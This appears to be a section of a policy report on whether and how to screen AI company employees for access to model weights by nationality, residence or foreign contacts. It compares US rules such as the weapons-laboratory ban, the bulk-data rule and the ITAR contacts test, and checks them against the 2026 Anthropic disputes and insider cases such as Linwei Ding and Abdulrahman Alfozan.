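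Officials published no draft, so outsiders don't know whether the plan was meant to exempt green-card holders, whether it would have covered prompting models as well as accessing their weights, or which models would have counted. Its effect would have depended on these choices. A ban on all non-citizens using any frontier model could have stopped much of the industry's research, while a ban on weight access for people on visas would have been more of an inconvenience for many of them, though a serious one for those who train the models.

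Ten days after the executive order, Lutnick imposed on Anthropic roughly the same bar that the industry had talked officials out of. On the public evidence, the company's foreign staff seem to have been caught by an order aimed at the models' users. The order covered customers everywhere, and Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff before he lifted the controls for the public. Still, companies and their foreign employees both learned that the government can take models away from those employees without a new law.

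### The Pentagon's case against Chinese employees

The Pentagon's argument arose from a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had supplied defence agencies since 2024 but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created in 2010 to keep suppliers from sabotaging military computer systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

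On 17 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, filed a sworn declaration in the case. He wrote that Anthropic employed foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens, and that this increased the risk to the military because China's National Intelligence Law could require those citizens to help its intelligence services. Michael acknowledged that other American AI companies also employ Chinese citizens, but he treated them differently because, in his view, their leaders had given the Pentagon security assurances and behaved in a way that earned its trust.

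The distinction has some merit. Outsiders can't see who opened which file inside an AI company, so a customer depends on its managers to run the controls and be willing to report problems. A customer who believes the managers are unreliable will see every other risk at the company as worse.

But the National Intelligence Law applies equally to a Chinese engineer at Anthropic and one at a competitor. If good controls reduce the risk enough at one company, the Pentagon should ask whether Anthropic has those controls. Michael's answer depended on the company's attitude in a contract dispute, which is weak evidence of whether an engineer could copy or tamper with a model. By accepting other companies' Chinese staff, he also conceded that an employer's safeguards can make such staff an acceptable risk, which is an argument against a nationality bar.

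### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

China adopted its National Intelligence Law in 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask people and organizations for necessary help. A person who obstructs lawful intelligence work can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The law also allows the agencies to work abroad. It does not specify whether citizens living abroad have the same duties as those in China, but it does not exempt them.

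Scholars agree on most of this text but disagree about how much it matters. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on China's security agencies, wrote soon after the law appeared that it moved Chinese law from defending against foreign spies towards making citizens help with intelligence gathering. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who translates Chinese statutes, thinks foreign commentators have made too much of Article 7, which he reads as a broad statement of principle with few specific powers behind it. But he also argues that the authorities can pressure Chinese citizens with or without this law.

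Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, reached a similar conclusion. Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei had argued that Chinese law limited what the security services could demand. Clarke found this unconvincing because a company in China has no effective way to resist a demand it considers unlawful.

If Clarke and Daum are right, the law is poor evidence about any individual. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco can ignore an intelligence officer's request, and an American court would not make her comply. She is exposed to pressure if she travels home or if the officer visits her parents. That pressure was possible before 2017, and other governments can apply it without a similar law.

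A rule based on the legal argument would also cover the wrong people if it used the export definition of a foreign person. The National Intelligence Law covers Chinese citizens who hold US green cards, but the export definition does not. In the example lab, a bar on all foreign persons would leave 114 Chinese citizens with green cards free to handle the weights, and would exclude 125 people from other countries, such as Canada and India, who have no duty under Chinese law. Neither the law nor the definition covers the 76 staff from China who have become US citizens.

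Michael's argument also creates a danger for anyone adapting the pathogen list. Category (G)(ii) covers people who act under the direction or control of a listed government. If Congress wrote a similar category for model weights and included China, an official who thought that the National Intelligence Law puts every Chinese citizen under the government's control could exclude all of them for their nationality, with no evidence about any one person's conduct. Congress could prevent this by requiring evidence that a person has accepted instructions from a government or agreed to act for it.

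### Anthropic's answer and the courts

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered Michael in a sworn declaration. According to the technology site AIChief, he said Anthropic staff go through the government's own security clearance vetting. He added that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had built the models meant for classified systems.

Ramasamy's reply directly answers the claim that Chinese employees might tamper with what the military receives, because only US citizens can get a security clearance, with rare exceptions. It is less complete for the company as a whole, since most of Anthropic's staff presumably have no clearance and a specialized military model may build on their earlier work. The reply also does not address theft of the commercial models, but the Pentagon had not designated Anthropic over theft. The supply-chain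 law is about sabotage of military systems, and an employee who sells a copy of Claude to China has not necessarily sabotaged anything.

The Pentagon's past dealings with Anthropic weaken Michael's case. Before the quarrel, its security agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. A facility clearance mostly concerns a company's owners, senior managers and procedures, so it doesn't prove that every employee is trustworthy. But Anthropic hired internationally throughout that period, and the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern before March 2026.

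Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled largely for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had punished the company for its public statements, denied it a chance to respond, and misused the supply-chain law. She didn't address the argument about foreign staff in her analysis. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's opaque AI model. The only factor specific to Anthropic was the government's lack of "trust" in it, which she found was mainly a response to the company's criticism.

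Several of Lin's findings still bear on the staff argument. Michael was negotiating the contract with Anthropic while he wrote the risk assessment. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, whose office would be better suited to judge whether Chinese employees posed a threat. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo Michael wrote on 2 March. Lin describes the memo as covering hidden functions in the software, contract terms and Anthropic's conduct in the press. Michael made his argument about foreign staff two weeks later, after Anthropic had sued. Courts normally judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and an argument first made during a lawsuit deserves extra scepticism.

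Lin also found that the Pentagon had not seriously considered less drastic measures, though the law requires it to. One obvious way to address a concern about Chinese employees was to insist that only cleared staff work on the Pentagon's version of Claude. If Ramasamy is right, Anthropic was already doing much of this.

Anthropic's case in Washington concerns a separate designation that Hegseth made under another law, section 4713 of title 41. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company argues that he skipped the required procedures and retaliated against it for its public positions. The federal appeals court in Washington let the designation stay in force while it considered the case, so in May Anthropic could keep its work with civilian agencies but could not take new Pentagon contracts.

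At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Judge Gregory Katsas was more sympathetic to the military's worry about depending on an unpredictable and fast-changing model. That worry is unrelated to who works at the company. When Lin ruled in late August, the Washington court had not decided, and the government's appeal against her March order was on hold until it did. No court had yet said whether Chinese employees can make an American AI company a supply-chain risk.

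### What eighteen days can show about a bar on all foreign persons

The June episode is the only real trial of such a ban at a leading AI company, though it was not designed as one. Anthropic's customers and foreign employees lost access at the same time, so any delay to the company's work could have come from either loss, or from the hours its engineers spent meeting with officials. Anthropic has published no figures on stalled projects or resignations.

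The most informative part is Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two models, while ordinary foreign customers still needed a licence. If officials had thought the staff were a serious route to Chinese or Russian intelligence, they would hardly have let them back to that model first. Alternatively, the government may have needed those employees. The engineers who understood the safeguards presumably included people on visas, and barring them from the model would have slowed any repair. Lutnick did not publicly explain the staff exemption, so this is a guess. Either way, the government decided that a blanket bar on staff was not worth keeping for more than two weeks.

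A longer bar would probably have worked differently. An engineer can spend two weeks writing documentation, using an older model or taking a holiday, but over a year she would look for another job, and her employer would start hiring people who needed no licence. Companies would also have to use the licensing system that Lutnick's order depended on. Each deemed-export application covers one person, so the example lab would need to file 315. Officials assess a résumé with each application, and the employee can't do the controlled work until they decide. The Commerce Department hasn't said whether it processed any applications for Anthropic's staff, so the episode provides no evidence on how long approvals would take or how often officials would refuse.

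The episode is also weak evidence of whether such orders deter foreign researchers from taking American jobs. A Korean researcher with offers from San Francisco and Seoul now knows that the American job could change within an evening, and the order's withdrawal in June does not rule out another for a later model. Any effect on hiring would take a year or more to appear, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of the entry bans and green-card delays that began before the order.

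Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. He was talking about customers, but a bar on all foreign staff would treat allies the same way.

A blanket restriction could still be justified in an emergency. If a company discovered that someone had been copying its weights and did not know who, it could reasonably freeze access for everyone who did not need it that week, including citizens, while investigators checked the logs. Freezing access only for foreign persons would let the thief keep access if the thief were American. As a standing rule, a bar on all foreign persons would also exclude hundreds of people on a ground that the government set aside for Anthropic's staff after two weeks.

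## Laws that screen by country, residence or contacts

The June 2026 order on Anthropic applied to nearly every non-citizen without a green card, while the pathogen list omits China. Three other US rules fall between these extremes. Since 2025, a law has kept citizens of four countries, including China, out of the working areas of nuclear weapons laboratories. A Justice Department rule limits who may handle large collections of Americans' personal data, based mainly on where a person lives and whom they work for. The State Department's rules on arms exports let some employers ask about an employee's ties to certain countries instead of relying on nationality.

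The differences are easiest to see with three people who work for the same American AI company:

- Mei is a Chinese citizen who lives in San Francisco on a work visa.
- Jun was born in China and is still a Chinese citizen. He also lives in San Francisco, but he has a green card.
- Tom is a British citizen who works remotely from Shanghai.

None of them has a criminal record, and no agency suspects them of anything. The table shows what would happen if each rule protected the company's weights.

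| | Mei (work visa) | Jun (green card) | Tom (in Shanghai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen list | Eligible | Eligible | In no category, but the FBI can't check him while he is abroad |
| Weapons-laboratory ban | No access without a waiver | Eligible | Eligible |
| Bulk-data rule | No restriction | No restriction | May work only under security conditions |
| Arms-export contacts test | Depends on her ties to China | Depends on his ties to China | Presumed to be a risk |

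The pathogen list would keep none of them out, because China is not a state sponsor of terrorism. Each of the other rules would affect a different group.

### Nuclear weapons laboratories: citizenship

Congress passed the weapons-laboratory ban in its defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, and the ban took effect on 15 April 2025. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* bars the Energy Department from admitting citizens or agents of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran to non-public areas that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The ban covers three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), the plants that produce weapons, and sites that support naval reactors.

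The law exempts US citizens, permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors and people who take part in certain official exchanges on nonproliferation and counterterrorism. It does not exempt refugees, so a Russian dissident with asylum in the United States would be barred until he got a green card.

Category (G)(ii) of the pathogen list covers an American who secretly works for a listed government. The ban in the weapons-laboratory law also covers agents, but it exempts citizens and permanent residents, so it would not stop an American who worked for China's intelligence service. The department would have to refuse him on other grounds.

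The Secretary of Energy, acting through the head of the NNSA, can waive the ban for an individual. At least 30 days before admitting the person, the Secretary must certify to Congress that:

- the person's admission is in the national security interests of the United States;
- the person will not see classified or restricted data;
- the department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
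- a background check did not find any previously unreported affiliation with the country's military or intelligence organizations.

The background check is a review of information from the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence. The last condition concerns only ties that the person had not reported, so a physicist who once worked at a Chinese military institute could get a waiver only if she had disclosed the job. The pathogen law allows no waivers.

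The ban affected few people. In February 2025 the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, told a House committee that about 100 citizens of the four countries worked there and that the number was already falling (Zhang 2025, *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders*). Livermore's director, Kimberly Budil, said her laboratory had about 60 Chinese citizens without green cards. Los Alamos announced in *NDAA*, a notice to outside researchers, that it would withdraw physical and computer access from citizens of the four countries when the ban began. Its 2026 job advertisements still state the ban, and the laboratory counts citizens of Hong Kong and Macau as Chinese. The laboratories don't seem to have published how many people left, moved to other work or received waivers.

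Los Alamos employs well over 10,000 people, so the ban applied to less than 1 percent of its staff. The same rule would exclude about 21 percent of the 1,000 people at the example lab. The ban's small effect on the weapons laboratories is therefore a poor guide to its effect on an AI company.

Congress added the ban to protect unclassified work related to the laboratories' secrets, which Chinese and Russian scientists could still access. The most important secrets have separate protection. Mason testified that past espionage at Los Alamos had generally involved classified information, which the laboratory denies to all foreign nationals. The other three directors at the hearing reported no confirmed cases of espionage at their laboratories in recent history.

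Anyone who cites the weapons laboratories as a model for AI companies therefore has to decide whether model weights are more like a warhead design or the laboratories' unclassified work. If weights are like a warhead design, the matching rule is the one for classified information, which would exclude Jun as well as Mei, along with all 504 non-citizens at the example lab. If they are more like the unclassified work, the four-country ban is the closer match. Its waiver would be of little use, though, because the Secretary can let Mei into a building only after certifying that she won't see the secrets inside, and an AI company could already let her into its offices without giving her the weights.

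### The argument over all seventeen laboratories

The ban covers only the three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories that work on weapons. Marco Rubio, then a senator, proposed a version for all 17, but Congress left it out of the final law (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). By June 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted unanimously for a bill with a ban covering all 17, which allowed waivers and exempted permanent residents (Ambrose, 2024, in an earlier article).

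In January 2026 eleven senators renewed the push, urging the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, partly because of competition over AI. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, they argued that the department could not properly vet so many people. About 3,200 Chinese nationals were approved to work at the laboratories in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. The senators also argued that vetting is not enough for people whom the Chinese government can intimidate abroad.

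Paul Dabbar, the department's under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, wants a wider ban for a different reason. He thinks the department's existing orders leave too much to the judgment of career officials and laboratory employees, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

A House bill introduced on 13 August 2026 would extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). It would allow waivers, but the department would have to tell Congress about each one within 30 days. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for the bill. In June, Senator Tom Cotton's office complained that opponents were blocking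 the Senate version (*Cotton, Lee to Wright*, 2026).

According to figures from Senator Cotton reported by the Free Beacon, about 1,900 Chinese nationals made short visits to the laboratories in fiscal 2025, 1,300 had long research assignments and 2,100 were formally employed there. These totals don't separate the weapons laboratories from the others, so they don't show what the existing ban achieved.

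An earlier restriction shows how a wider ban could disrupt scientific exchange. In 1999, after allegations of Chinese nuclear spying, Congress imposed a moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries. According to the Arms Control Association, it disrupted normal contact between American and foreign scientists, although officials granted a few waivers. The moratorium would not have applied to Wen Ho Lee, the scientist at the centre of the allegations, because he was a naturalized US citizen. He eventually pleaded guilty to mishandling defence information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

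The senators' point about numbers is reasonable for a department with thousands of visitors a year, but weaker for weights, because a company that limits access to 100 people can look carefully at each of them. The point about intimidation applies fully to weights, but the ban exempts Jun, whose parents may live in the same city as Mei's.

To use this law for weights, Congress would have to change what the law means by access. The law forbids admission to an area, but an engineer in San Francisco can copy a file from a data centre in Iowa without going near it. Los Alamos has already gone beyond the law's wording by cutting off computer access. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, an earlier text of the House bill, would fit weights better because it refers to access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology".

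Congress would also have to decide who grants waivers. The Energy Department owns its laboratories and knows what happens in them, but no federal official has a similar role at an AI company. A wait of at least 30 days per person might be tolerable for a new employee, but much less so for an engineer needed to fix a failing training run that night.

An AI company could easily copy one part of the arrangement. Congress's explanatory statement on the ban allows a laboratory to partition a facility used for both weapons work and basic research, such as Livermore's fusion laser, so that the ban applies only to part of it. The company could divide its systems the same way and let Mei work on everything except the stored weights.

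The Energy Department also has a rule that requires approval instead of imposing a ban. At Berkeley Lab, which does no weapons work, anyone who is a citizen of a state sponsor of terrorism, was born in one or is affiliated with one needs approval from the department's under secretary for science before getting access. This includes green-card holders but not naturalized US citizens. The rule covers more people than the pathogen list's nationality bar, but it is less strict with each of them.

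### Bulk personal data: residence and employer

Foreign governments can use large collections of Americans' health, financial or location records to find people to blackmail or recruit. In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Justice Department to restrict access to such records, and the department published its rule in January 2025. DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* names six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Attorney General chooses them with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce, and must find, among other things, that each country poses a significant risk of exploiting the data. The list therefore addresses theft and misuse of data, unlike the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

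The rule applies when a company gives data access to a "covered person". An individual is a covered person if he or she is:

- a foreign person who lives mainly in a country of concern;
- a foreign person who works for the government of such a country, or for a company that is based there, organized under its laws or at least half owned by it;
- any person whom the Attorney General designates, for instance for acting on behalf of such a country.

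The data rule uses "foreign person" in an unusual sense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person or U.S. person* (2025), anyone physically in the United States is a US person, including a citizen of a country of concern. Mei is therefore a US person under the data rule but a foreign person under the export rules. A Justice Department FAQ, quoted on the University of Washington's UW Research page *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, confirms that the automatic categories exclude US persons.

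Mei would not become a covered person even if she left the AI company to work in the San Francisco office of a Chinese one. A Chinese citizen who lives in Paris is not a covered person either, unless she works for a Chinese employer or the Attorney General designates her.

Tom is a covered person because he lives in Shanghai. An American colleague living next door would not be one, because US citizens remain US persons wherever they live. Permanent residents do too, so Jun could spend several months in Shanghai with his parents without becoming a covered person. The exemption makes some sense in a rule about whom American companies deal with, but it suits the protection of model weights less well, because the police in Shanghai can seize any of these people's laptops.

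Tom could keep his job, because the duties fall on the company and the rule makes most employment of covered persons a "restricted" transaction, which is lawful if the company meets security requirements. *Employment agreement*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the example of an American financial company that hires a data scientist living in a country of concern to build an AI assistant. He would have administrator rights to download customers' financial records in bulk. The company may hire him if it meets the security requirements. In another example, a genetic-testing company employs an IT team in a country of concern with access to Americans' genomic data. The rule prohibits that outright.

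The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency for computer security, wrote the requirements. They include access controls, logs, and measures such as masking or encryption that keep the covered person from seeing the data in usable form. In practice, the data scientist can have the job without being able to read the customers' records.

The rule's definition of access would suit weights well. It includes the ability to read, copy, decrypt or divert data through any computer system, including a cloud service. It also disregards security measures, so although encryption is one of the conditions for employing Tom, the rule still applies to him when his files are encrypted.

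Model weights are not personal data, however, so the rule doesn't restrict Tom's access to them today, though export law may. To cover weights, the Justice Department would have to add them as a protected category and set a different trigger. The current triggers depend on how many people the data covers, such as the financial records of more than 10,000 Americans or the genomes of more than 100. A trigger for weights would have to depend on what the model can do.

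Masking would not work for weights, because a scrambled copy would be useless for research. The company would have to give Tom a way to use the model without copying it.

The larger problem is that the rule would exclude nobody at the example lab, since all 1,000 staff work in the United States. An argument for the rule is that China's police can detain Tom or search his home but can't do that to Mei, and American prosecutors can arrest her if she steals something. But she could copy the weights in San Francisco and fly out of the country before anyone noticed.

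The Attorney General's power to designate people is the only part of the rule that could apply to Mei or Jun. eCFR's *Designation of covered persons* requires the Attorney General to consult the State Department first. The power covers US citizens and anyone "likely" to act for a country of concern, so the government can designate someone before they have done anything. But an official has to know about the person and be willing to name them, as with the pathogen programme's discretionary bar.

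### Arms exports: contacts

The arms-export rule was a response to complaints from American allies. When a British company buys American radar parts under a US licence, some of its engineers may hold a second passport or come from a third country. The State Department used to treat sharing the parts' designs with such an engineer as a further export that needed its own approval. Foreign companies therefore had to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which raised human rights and privacy concerns in allied countries. The State Department created an exemption in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011).

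The current version, the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, has two routes to access. The ordinary one still depends on nationality, allowing access for regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, subject to conditions such as a non-disclosure agreement.

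An employer can use the other route only where its country's laws prevent it from applying the nationality test. It must then rely on a security clearance from its own government, or else have employees sign non-disclosure agreements and screen them for "substantive contacts" with the countries to which the United States restricts arms sales, including China. The regulation lists these contacts:

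- regular travel to such a country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it;
- business relationships with people from it;
- a residence there;
- a salary or other continuing payment from it;
- other acts that indicate a risk of diversion, meaning that the item could end up with someone who is not authorized to have it.

Under the regulation, nationality alone does not prohibit access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from one of the most restricted countries, the employer must presume a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The employer must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the department on request.

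Strictly, the test would not apply to Mei, Jun or Tom. It covers only foreign employers, and only transfers that take place entirely within the employer's own country. An American arms company would need a licence to show its designs to Mei, but not to Jun, who counts as a US person. A British arms company could not use the exemption to send designs to Tom in Shanghai.

But suppose their AI company adopted the test for weights. Tom has a home in China, so the company would have to presume he was a risk. It would have to ask Mei and Jun the same questions, because a green card makes no difference. Jun would probably pass if he left China at 18, has no close family there and hasn't been back, but Mei would probably fail if she visits Chengdu twice a year and owns a flat there.

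The test is much better than the other rules at finding ties that matter, such as a second salary. But its item about contact with "nationals", read literally, would cover a weekly phone call to one's mother. At the example lab, that reading would make nearly all of the 380 staff from China presumed risks, including the 76 who have become US citizens. The weapons-laboratory ban would exclude only 190 of them. So a rule that formally rejects nationality as a criterion could affect about twice as many Chinese-born staff as one that relies on it.

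A version for people who handle model weights would need a narrower list of ties. It could include payments, property, business interests and dealings with officials, but leave out ordinary contact with friends and relatives. It would then miss an engineer if police threatened her brother and she didn't report it. She is more likely to report such a threat if doing so doesn't automatically end her access to the weights.

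The test also depends on honest answers, since an employer can't see its staff's bank accounts or phone calls, and a recruited spy would lie. The employer's own interests may also lead it to overlook a brilliant engineer's consulting work in Beijing, or it may be too suspicious of a colleague with a Chinese name. The five-year record gives the State Department some way to catch overlooked ties, but an employee who is wrongly suspected has no way under the regulation to contest the employer's judgment.

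### When their circumstances change

Small changes in the lives of the three people would alter the results in ways that don't always match the risk:

- **Mei gets a green card.** The weapons-laboratory ban stops applying to her that day. Her family, travel and property in China are the same as the day before, so the contacts test gives the same result.
- **Mei moves back to Shanghai and keeps her job.** She becomes a covered person under the data rule. The contacts test, which she had probably failed already, gives the same answer.
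- **Tom moves to Singapore.** He stops being a covered person, although a Chinese official who befriended him in Shanghai can still call him. The contacts test would still count recent contact.
- **Jun accepts a paid part-time post at a state university in China.** He has a green card, so neither the weapons-laboratory ban nor the automatic categories of the data rule apply to him. The pathogen list's nine categories don't cover him either.

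A security officer would most want to know about Jun's new salary, and only the contacts test would routinely reveal it. The salary might be harmless, since many professors hold posts in two countries. The Attorney General could designate him, or HHS could use its discretion if he worked in a pathogen laboratory, but only after an agency had learned of a connection and judged it serious enough.

A company that asked Jun every year about outside income would at least have his signed answer. If he had disclosed the post, the company could decide whether to move him to work that didn't need the weights. If he had hidden it, the company could act on the false statement without proving that he meant to steal anything.

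## Insider cases at AI companies checked against the list

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, did roughly what a security officer would fear from Jun. He had a green card, worked secretly for Chinese companies, and copied Google's trade secrets for about a year. None of the list's nine categories covered him. Of the ten people in the cases below, the pathogen list would apparently have kept out only one, an Iranian on a student visa. Juries have convicted two of the ten, and the claims against the other eight are allegations.

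### Linwei Ding

Ding is a Chinese citizen who came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google in 2019 and got his green card in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models.

He uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors said he tried to avoid notice by first copying the material into Apple's note-taking app and turning the notes into PDFs, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. They counted more than 500 files in the 2024 indictment and more than 1,000 in a revised indictment a year later. The files covered Google's AI chips, its custom networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could use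 them to learn how to build the machines that train a model, but they did not include a model's weights.

Within months of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which, according to a company document, only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He also applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company, and that he had an intern scan his badge at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

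In December 2023, seven months after the main uploads ended, Google learned that Ding had been uploading files, and an internal investigator confronted him. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not plan to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google found out about his pitch to Chinese investors, and the FBI soon searched his house.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.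 Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The United States has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

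If Google had used the FBI's security risk assessment, with renewals every three years, Ding would have had one check when he joined in 2019 and another in 2022, around the time of his first uploads. Judging by the public record, he would have passed both. If Congress had added China to the nationality bar, the bar would have kept him out only until he got his green card in 2021, which was before he had copied anything.

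The discretionary bar on suspected agents of a foreign power would probably not have stopped him either, since no agency is known to have suspected him before Google confronted him. His case also shows a weakness in the definition of such an agent, which was not written to cover someone who takes secrets to China for his own profit without working for its government. For citizens and green-card holders, surveillance law generally requires that the person knowingly act for a foreign power, and a private start-up counts as a foreign power only if a foreign government directs and controls it. In the reported evidence, Ding's clearest link to the Chinese state is his application to the talent programme, which he made after the uploads had ended. Reasonable suspicion is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an agency that had known everything might still have barred him.

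Ding is now in category (B), which covers convictions, because each count carries up to ten years in prison. He will stay there unless he wins his appeal or later has his record cleared. The category could keep him away from another company's secrets, but he was convicted only after he had taken Google's.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, is a Saudi citizen who studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years, and has had a green card since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty.

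On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in a conference room. Executives used the room for their own meetings and for briefings with government officials. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, summarizes what prosecutors allege:

- Alfozan had used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders worked.
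- A chatbot account linked to his wife had received questions about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card, and about this particular device.
- On 5 October he entered the room, where he had no authority to be, and appeared to look behind the television.
- The same day, security staff found his bag in another room with a second, similar recorder inside.

The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

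At first prosecutors emphasized his connections to Saudi Arabia. They said that a member of the royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project, and that a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets his wife and baby used to leave the country the day after his arrest, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and asked an internal tool about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company, Humain. His lawyers answered that he had booked the flight before the investigation, had lived in the United States for 15 years, and had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November.

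By mid-November prosecutors had retreated somewhat, saying they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign government's agent. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying there was no spy story in front of him for now, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have good reasons to keep trade secrets on his computer, but the recordings are harder to explain. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked the court the next day to return him to custody, citing his extensive communications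 with Saudi officials, and that the parties were due in court on 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

The state-sponsor bar would have missed Alfozan both because Saudi Arabia isn't on the list and because he has a green card. The country lists in the weapons-laboratory ban and the bulk-data rule don't include Saudi Arabia either, so borrowing one of them would not have helped. The category for people who work for a listed government would not cover him even if prosecutors proved that he was working for the Saudi government.

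Saudi Arabia counts as a foreign power, so the discretionary bar could apply to him in principle. But an agency would have had to suspect him before September 2026, and nothing public suggests that one did. Even after the FBI searched his home and phone, prosecutors did not claim to have evidence that he was an agent.

His ties to Saudi Arabia were public. He was a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, and he had said on a podcast that he wanted to build up expertise in the United States before eventually returning home. A company that asked about foreign business interests could easily have learned this. But it would have learned the same about many immigrants who never hid a recorder, since people who move abroad for work often invest at home and think about returning.

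A rule on weight access might not have affected the alleged act, because planting a recorder requires only an entry badge and a few minutes alone in a room. If OpenAI had barred Alfozan from the weights but left him in his job, as a pathogen laboratory may do with a restricted person, he could still have entered the conference room.

### People who left for American competitors

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI said it discovered the copying in a review of its security logs.

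Apple makes similar claims on a larger scale in a suit it filed in July 2026 against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan, and a former iPhone engineer. By the end of November, Apple had listed at least 481 trade secrets that it says OpenAI took through job candidates and new hires, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. Apple accuses Tan, once a senior Apple executive, of moving tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer. OpenAI denies wanting or needing Apple's secrets and has countersued. The dispute is about devices and their design, so it has little bearing on models.

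Nothing in either suit would have put these people in a barred category, and neither suit depends on anyone's nationality. The discretionary bar does not cover these cases, because an American competitor is not a foreign power. An AI company may lose more secrets to American competitors than to foreign governments, since its staff change jobs often and its nearest competitors are a few miles away. The public harm is smaller when weights go to another American company that has safeguards, so a government designing a screen might reasonably leave such cases to the civil courts.

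### Two cases from outside AI models

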